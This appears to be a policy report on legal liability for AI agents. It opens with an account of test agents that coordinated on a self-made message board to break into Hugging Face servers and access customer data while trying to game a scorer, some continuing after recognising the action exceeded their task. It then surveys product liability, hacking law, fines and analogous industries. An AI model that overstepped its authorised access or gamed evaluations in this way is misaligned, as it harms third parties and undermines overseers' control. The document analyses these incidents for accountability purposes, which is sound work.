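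In one set of tests, a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. The research organisation METR later sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

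The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

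Some agents declined to take part in the attack. Others recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent objected in its reasoning to harming real systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that one of its own alerts flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and that its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day and then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI found out days after the attack began.

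OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do. In later experiments, the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was monitoring models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

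These are OpenAI's own figures, and the estimate may partly reflect hindsight because the company improved its monitors while studying the incident. METR can't confirm the figures. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR's investigators had six days on site and that the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside their remit.

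OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it could have failed in either role. As the developer, it trained a model that learned to cheat. Over one training run, agents tried more often to probe systems beyond their task, and the training reinforced these attempts. OpenAI also suspects that the unauthorised messages resulted from training agents to work together.

But the weak sandbox, the missing monitors and the warnings that never reached the right people were failures of supervision. A bank that rented a model and ran it the same way would have made the same mistakes, but as a deployer. The incident is therefore weaker evidence for penalising developers than it appears. It does show that "developer" has to include a company that uses its model only internally. Choosing whom to penalise was easy in this case because one company held every control.

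Part of the monitoring would be difficult for anyone else to copy, because developers often withhold a model's full reasoning from customers. A deployer can read its agent's actions but may not be able to monitor the reasoning behind them.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By 26 August, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was on hold. It also required monitoring of reasoning in many more tests, and told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't tell within 30 minutes whether a severe alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says the work has caused significant costs and delays. No court had ordered these measures, although the prospect of lawsuits may have played a part. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for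 ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

At least two lawsuits have followed, but public reports show no fine. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on 29 September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety practices. He says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

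Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The penalty would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 attacking agents. Neither amount would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size, and an unreleased test model has no sales from which to surrender profits.

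Misleading statements could cost a developer more because they reach many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. But a developer can avoid such penalties by promising less about safety, which wouldn't help the next company in Hugging Face's position. The court orders may therefore be the most important part of Bonta's request.

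An OpenAI spokesperson complained that California's suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint has some merit, since METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). These incidents may justify a rule that covers every developer, but they also make it harder for any developer to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

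### Defective products

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm done by defective products, including harm to bystanders. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A victim of a booking agent might argue that the developer could have trained the model to ask before changing a stranger's booking. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Opus 5 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5. A lawyer could cite Opus 5 as evidence that a safer design was possible, provided Anthropic could already have built it when it released Mythos 5.

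A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk. A warning that a model sometimes gets around access controls is easy to give and would help a deployer decide what to restrict, but it does not help the stranger on the waiting list, who never sees it.

Courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, points out in a summary of its model bill. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about the app's design. That helps plaintiffs, but product liability mostly covers injury and damage to property, so a business that has only lost money may recover nothing. It also usually requires that the company sold or distributed the product, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal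 use only.

In its summary of a second bill, the Future of Life Institute also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can do little to test or fix the model. If so, a legislature that wants to deter developers should consider making such clauses unenforceable.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable without fault if its model is defective and causes harm, even when another company has built the model into its own product. The claimant still has to prove a defect, but courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if it doesn't, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

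A manufacturer is normally not liable for defects that appear after the sale, unless they are caused by something it still controls, such as a software update. This rule suits AI well because a developer still controls a model on its own servers but not a copy on a stranger's laptop. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

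Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work. Neither Hugging Face nor the stranger who lost a place in a fitness class could have claimed. The directive provides compensation and no penalties, so it will deter developers mainly where agents hurt people or destroy their belongings.

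### Hacking laws and intent

A human who did what OpenAI's agents did would risk prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Its offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access. OpenAI meant to test its models and, as far as anyone has shown, didn't mean them to enter Hugging Face. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that a hacker has to act "knowingly".

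Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, argues that current law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person would be prosecuted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His claim is accurate enough for hacking offences but slightly overstated for the law as a whole, since negligence claims remain possible.

LASST is trying to close the gap with existing law by suing OpenAI. California's hacking statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST combines this statute with AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming the AI, to argue that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer.

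The argument may not be enough. AB 316 removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents entered systems that belonged to Hugging Face.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that Congress amend the federal statute so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The statute already allows some victims to sue, but they have to prove the same intentional access. A new right to sue would therefore help only if Congress also relaxed the intent requirement, for instance by making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to stop one's agents from hacking.

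### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil made the fullest case for strict developer liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems the same way. A victim wouldn't have to identify the precaution the developer missed, which is difficult when only the developer understands how it built the model.

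Strict liability can't fully deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a careless way of running a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The average cost of that risk is $100 million. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the risk costs it only $5 million on average, and liability gives it no reason to account for the other $95 million.

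Weil would make up the difference with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When a small incident shows that a developer ran the risk of an uninsurable disaster, the court would charge the developer for that risk. Here the award would be $95 million divided by one-tenth, or $950 million. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", is the sort of case he had in mind, because it did fairly modest harm but exposed a much larger danger.

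The reasoning is sound, but the right award depends on the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows. If the chance is one in a million rather than one in 10,000, the award falls from $950 million to $9.5 million. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement Weil wants to drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and an award of $950 million for $1 million of harm would be 950 times the compensation.

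A penalty that a legislature sets in advance might suit Weil's purpose better. That ratio applies to punitive damages, whereas fines are subject to a separate constitutional ban on excessive fines. A regulator could also impose such a penalty after a near miss in which nobody had a loss worth suing over. The maximum would have to be higher than some state AI laws allow. California's SB 53, for example, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

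Critics of strict liability usually object that it would slow useful releases. Suppose the booking agents bring the public $1 billion of benefits a year and do $500 million of harm, while the developer makes $300 million before fines. If its fines equal the harm on average, the developer loses $200 million a year and may withdraw a model that does more good than harm. American vaccine manufacturers withdrew products over liability in the 1980s.

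But instead of withdrawing, the developer could spend the $25 million on retraining, which would halve the harm and therefore the fines, and leave it with a profit of $25 million. It could also raise its prices, since the deployers get much of the benefit. So the objection applies mainly to services whose harm nobody can prevent cheaply and whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. Medical research and open-weight models might be examples, but a paid booking agent is a much weaker one.

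Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to the worst cases. Ohm recommends it for serious physical injury or death from AI-related cyber incidents, and the Future of Life Institute for catastrophic harm. These limits would protect most useful releases but would exclude almost everything that booking agents do from strict liability.

### When a supplier acts as its customer's agent

A supplier can also be liable when its customer has handed it a legal duty. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He got none of them and sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer.

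In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California let the main discrimination claims go ahead. US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished Workday's role from that of a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.

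Workday said in court papers that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period relevant to the case. A single judgment against Workday could change screening at thousands of employers, each of which might have had too few applications to detect the bias on its own.

The theory covers only some AI developers. A company that sells a finished agent for hiring or lending has taken over its customer's decision, as Workday allegedly did, but one that only rents out the underlying model has a good argument that it is more like the maker of the spreadsheet. The theory also depends on a statute that covers the regulated party's agents, so it wouldn't by itself help a business whose booking system an AI agent had broken into.

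### Three bills in Congress

Three recent proposals would make US developers liable, on very different standards.

| Proposal | Whom it reaches | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Product liability, including defective design and failure to warn | Civil suits by victims and by federal and state attorneys general |
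| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Developers and those who deploy agents | Recklessness, by most accounts | Civil and criminal liability for hacking |
| CLAIM Act, discussion draft (October 2026) | Developers | Strict liability | Civil claims by people harmed |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, ending the argument over whether they are, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). It would also help plaintiffs who can't see inside a model. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and other causes don't fully explain it.

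A one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee sets out when a deployer would be liable, and much would depend on whether connecting a model to new tools counts as a substantial modification. Deployers could also ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is convenient for victims, who get a defendant that can pay, but a deployer that could prevent harm by restricting its agent might then have little reason to do so.

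Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, is narrower and harsher. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would hold operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc instead writes that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence.

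The difference between recklessness and negligence could decide a case like OpenAI's. To be reckless, a company usually has to know of a serious risk and ignore it. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't grasp what those signs meant. A prosecutor might struggle to prove recklessness on those facts, while a negligence claim could rest on the company's failure to pass the warnings on. A recklessness standard could also reward companies for not looking too closely at their own agents, unless the law required them to monitor and report.

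Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) avoids this problem. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue them, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This simple approach is attractive in a case like Hugging Face's, where one company did everything. In the gym case, though, Anthropic would apparently be responsible for an agent that somebody else had set up with another supplier's tools. The Act is also the proposal most likely to discourage open-weight releases, unless the final text limits liability for copies that a developer no longer controls.

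Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agrees with Trahan that developers should be the target. According to Stanciuc, he told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But he and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, use this argument to support relying on existing liability law instead of new rules. Ohm also thinks that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could do a good deal, but he still wants Congress to adopt strict liability. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for developers. Existing law makes creators liable only some of the time, so Congress will have to change it if Bessent wants them to be liable for whatever their models do.

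## What happened when liability moved between makers and operators

Deployers might become careless if the law made developers pay for whatever their models do. If the law spared developers instead, deployers might take more care, or nobody might have a reason to. Nobody has tested this on AI agents, but legislatures and courts have moved liability between makers and operators in other industries, and economists have measured some of the effects.

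### Small aircraft

By the 1980s, American makers of small private planes faced hundreds of lawsuits a year, some over planes they had built decades earlier. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the maker over accidents in planes more than 18 years old, so owners and pilots who crashed an older plane could no longer expect compensation from the company that built it.

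Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to test whether owners and pilots then took more care. This is usually hard to measure, because makers may build less safe products while their customers become more careful. Here the makers could hardly respond, since they had designed the planes at least 18 years earlier. Any change in accidents at the age limit should therefore come from the owners and pilots.

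Helland and Tabarrok compared the change after 1994 for planes over 18 years old with the change for younger planes, whose makers were still liable, because flying might have become safer for everyone. They also adjusted for the model, the year of construction and the gradual effects of age. In a 2008 working-paper version, with a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, the annual chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 planes. Tabarrok gives the published estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

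In the working paper, accidents also fell by a similar amount among planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, although this was not statistically significant. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, so the fall probably wasn't caused by something else that happens when planes turn 18.

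Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Some of these estimates are shaky. In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok estimate that night flying fell by two-thirds, but they had survey data for only two years after the law. They also found that minor accidents fell by almost 100% and serious ones not at all, which they thought implausible. In the published version, serious accidents without a mechanical failure fell too. The direction of the main result is more believable than its exact size.

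Liability on makers had also made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35%. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. The fall in sales probably had other causes, such as the recession of the early 1980s.

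Something similar could happen with AI agents. If liability made new models expensive or delayed their release, some deployers would keep running old models, and others would switch to open-weight models that no developer monitors. Whether this would do harm depends on whether newer models are safer. Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations suggest that Anthropic's recent models are safer than its older ones, but that OpenAI's are not.

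The main result is harder to apply to agents, because the right to sue had worked as a kind of insurance for owners and pilots. Suppose a booking agent also makes ten mistakes a year that cost its own deployer $20,000 each, such as hiring a whole sports hall for one customer. The approval step, which costs $100,000, would prevent six of them and save $120,000. The deployer will introduce the step if it bears these losses, but not if it can recover them from the developer. For this kind of harm, relieving the developer of liability should make the deployer more careful, as it did with pilots.

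A break-in, however, harms a stranger. If the deployer faces no penalty for the break-in, ending the developer's liability gives the deployer no new reason to prevent it, and neither company will take care. Congress partly avoided this problem with planes by letting people who were not aboard still sue the maker, such as someone whose house a plane hits.

Fines on developers are less worrying, because they don't insure the deployer against anything. Deployers are likely to become careless only if the legislature fines developers instead of deployers, or if they can pass their own fines on to the developer.

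Pilots also know a lot about the risks they take. Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and its consumers have plenty of safety information, so relieving makers of liability in other industries might not have the same effect. A small company that has just started using an agent probably knows much less about what can go wrong.

The 1994 law may be a better model for open-weight releases, where the developer also can't correct copies already in use. A legislature could end the developer's liability for those copies after a few years. It could also adopt two of the law's limits. A maker that knowingly concealed required safety information from the aviation regulator remains liable, and a replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Similarly, an AI developer that hid bad test results would remain liable, and an updated model would start its own liability period.

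### Medical implants

In the 1980s, a company called Vitek made artificial jaw joints, each containing about five cents' worth of a DuPont plastic. Many broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money but had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling plastic for the joints. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

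DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the other suppliers required customers to promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and prove they had enough insurance or assets to do so.

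Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how this affected new implants. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because demand for those might have fallen anyway. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents on plastics did not fall, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business. The abstract of the 2022 published version reports the same pattern.

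Hospital data showed no significant fall in the number of implant operations, which suggests that fear of implants among patients does not explain the decline in patents. American firms' patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Together, these findings make it likely that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline.

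Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. This figure doesn't fully count the benefit of avoiding implants that would have failed, so it doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. It lets a supplier ask a court to dismiss a case early, unless the supplier also made or sold the implant or supplied material that failed to meet the agreed specifications. A supplier can also be liable as the maker if it is under common ownership with a maker that cannot pay. Within about five years, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

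A general-purpose model is like DuPont's plastic in that one company sells it to customers in many industries, knows little about most of their products and has far more money than many of them. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen.

In the earlier example, the developer makes $300,000 a year from each booking company and would expect $500,000 a year in fines for that company's break-ins. If the developer couldn't make the model safer, it would do best to ban booking agents and keep its other customers. Careful booking companies would lose access too, unless the developer could tell them apart from careless ones.

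The comparison fails in an important way, because an AI model makes decisions and a plastic doesn't. A developer may be able to train its model to break in less often for every customer at once, whereas DuPont could not have made its plastic suitable for jaws without working out how a jaw joint would wear. A developer also keeps control of a model on its own servers, but DuPont lost control of its plastic after selling it.

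AI developers also have more to lose by withdrawing than the implant suppliers did. Sales of polymers for implants were worth only 0.005% of sales to other industries, so suppliers could stop selling them with almost no loss of revenue. The leading AI companies are unlikely to give up agents, which are a major product for them, but they might well refuse customers in a small and risky field such as medical dosing. The developer of a free open-weight model is closer to DuPont's position, because it has no sales of the model to lose.

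DuPont won at trial but left the market because of the cost of defending itself. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by fining developers only for failures in what they control and by dropping weak cases quickly. The 1998 law did something similar for suppliers.

Lawsuits against the makers of finished devices seem to have narrower effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo studied leading medical device firms. After lawsuits, defendants launched fewer new products, and so did other firms selling the same type of device. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the firms' patenting did not slow. So a penalty on a company that sells a finished agent for one purpose, such as hiring, is less likely to affect unrelated uses than a penalty on the company that trained the model. Fewer launches aren't necessarily bad, because some of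 the products that were never launched may have been dangerous.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

A self-driving car is the closest existing product to an AI agent, because it also chooses its own actions. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes a second law that builds on this by adding new parties who answer for driving offences and accidents.

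The second law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, divides responsibility according to what each party can control.

| Party | Main responsibility | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, the company behind the system | Making sure the car still drives safely and legally | Developer |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no one in charge in the car | Detecting and responding to problems on the journey | Deployer |
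| User-in-charge, a person in the car who could take control | Taking over when the car demands it | User |

Under UK law, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. Parliament made exceptions for someone who ignores a demand to take over or tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. The user must have enough time to respond to a demand, and if the user doesn't respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely.

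In the UK, the government can fine the company behind a self-driving system when the car commits a traffic infraction, meaning anything that would have been an offence if a person had been driving. Parliament also told regulators to assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind. A law on AI agents could make the same assumption, so regulators would not have to ask what the agent intended.

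The company avoids this fine only if the operator's failure to meet its own licence requirements wholly caused the infraction. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't avoid a fine by pointing to a deployer's small mistake, and the deployer would still face a penalty for it. Both companies must also be in good financial standing, which reduces the risk that neither can pay.

A regulator can also order the company to make similar infractions less likely in all the cars it is responsible for. For an AI agent, this might mean retraining the model after a break-in by one deployer's agent.

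British drivers get immunity only in cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. Without that condition, relieving the driver of liability would be reckless. Few AI agents would pass an equivalent test, so a legislature that wants to relieve deployers or users should first require good evidence that the agent is safe without supervision in the setting where it will work.

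Nobody yet knows how the British rules will affect conduct. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation only in the second half of 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* notes that the government has not yet responded to a consultation that covered enforcement and authorisation.

### California and Cruise

California allowed cars to operate without drivers but did not provide for anyone to be ticketed in the driver's place. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it.

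Under AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, police have been able to send the manufacturer of a driverless car a notice of noncompliance since July 2026. The notice carries no fine, but it goes on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notices will therefore change a company's behaviour only if the department acts on them, and they are too recent to show whether it will. With a similar notice for AI agents, developers would at least learn of break-ins that only the victim had noticed.

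The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suggests a permit can matter more than a fine. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the dragging.

Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 as a criminal fine. All three penalties were for misleading or incomplete reporting, not for the way the car had driven. They totalled about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise.

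California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country and changed the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. Nobody can tell how much each sanction contributed because so much happened at once, but the loss of the permits clearly stopped the cars months before the fines came.

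Cruise was both developer and deployer, like OpenAI in the Hugging Face attack, so the case can't show which role it is better to penalise. It does suggest that regulators should penalise concealment separately, because a developer that has to pay for every incident has a reason to hide incidents.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

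In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee was solely to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee had settled separately with the victims. Tesla said it would appeal.

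McGee was legally responsible for the car and could have died in the crash, but he still looked away from the road, and he testified that he had trusted the technology too much. His liability did not make him a reliable supervisor. The employee who approves a booking agent's actions is in a similar position, because after hundreds of harmless requests it is tempting to approve the next one without reading it.

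The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. Federal crash investigators had recommended this kind of restriction to carmakers in 2017, and it would have worked even with an inattentive driver. The equivalent for a developer would be a model that refuses to act on other companies' systems without authorisation, even if its deployer's employees readily click "approve".

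One jury's verdict, reached more than six years after the crash, can't show that sharing liability makes driving safer. Tesla has since changed its marketing, but in response to a regulator. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the name "Autopilot" misled customers and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing in the state. Drivers may now have a better idea of what the system can do, but dropping the name doesn't change how the car handles a junction.

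## Setting the amount: what fines have done to companies' conduct

The fines on Cruise were tiny compared with what General Motors had spent on it, so the case is little help in predicting how a company would respond to a fine large enough to notice. Real companies may weigh expected fines against the cost of precautions less carefully than the deployer in the invented example does, for instance because their managers expect to leave before the fine arrives. Economists and criminologists have studied how companies respond to punishment for pollution, unsafe workplaces and false accounts, and their findings are the best available guide to how large a fine should be and what else a regulator needs.

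### Mixed results from the reviews

The broadest review found no clear evidence that punitive sanctions reduce corporate offending. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, included 265 studies and separately examined new laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Ten company-level studies of punitive sanctions gave an average correlation of 0.083 with lower offending, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.02 to 0.18, so the data fit both no effect and a modest one.

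Mixtures did slightly better, with a statistically significant average of 0.114 across six company-level studies. A follow-up using 58 studies, *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), found that regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on the follow-up, credits inspections with much of this effect because they raise the chance of detecting an offence.

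This is weak evidence that fines fail, because regulators tend to fine the worst companies. At any one time, the companies with the most fines may also have the most violations, even if every fine deterred some. Most of the studies compared companies at a single time, so they can't rule this out. However, Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs were more likely to report deterrence. A few studies with better designs are more informative than the average.

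### The size of a fine

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators imposed 24 fines for excessive water pollution in that period, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The effect roughly halved in the second year.

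Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. In a later paper, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that many plants already within their limits also reduced their discharges when regulators fined another plant.

The size of a fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. If this held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%.

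Even the average fine looks too small to explain the response. The 24 fines came to about $2,700 for each of the mills' 423 recorded violations. The mills probably also feared bad publicity, a hostile regulator or larger fines for the next offence, and Shimshack and Ward mention all three as possible consequences. Twenty-four fines are a small sample, so the true effect could be well above or below two-thirds. But a simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine gives a similar figure, 62%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a complicated statistical model.

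A larger problem for anyone regulating AI agents is that the mills' violations were easy to detect. Mills reported their discharges every month, regulators had to inspect each mill at least once a year, and employees who falsified a report could go to prison. A mill manager already knew that the regulator could see the mill's violations, and learned from a fine elsewhere that the regulator was now willing to punish them.

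When a deployer's agent breaks into booking systems, three in four of the break-ins go undetected, and a fine on a competitor doesn't change that. The first fine on a deployer might therefore deter other deployers much less than a fine on a mill deters other mills, unless deployers also had to report incidents regularly and regulators checked their logs.

The amount of a fine may matter more when misconduct is very profitable. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate by Atkinson that the largest violations of the US Clean Air Act remained profitable after the fines. A modest fine may persuade a mill to maintain its equipment, but it may not persuade a company to give up a major source of profit. Similarly, a developer might retrain a model to avoid a modest fine but not withdraw its best-selling agent.

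### The chance of getting caught

Under the expected-penalty rule, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. It is unclear whether people respond this way. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that in earlier research, some studies of crime found that a higher chance of punishment had more effect than a harsher punishment, while experiments found the opposite.

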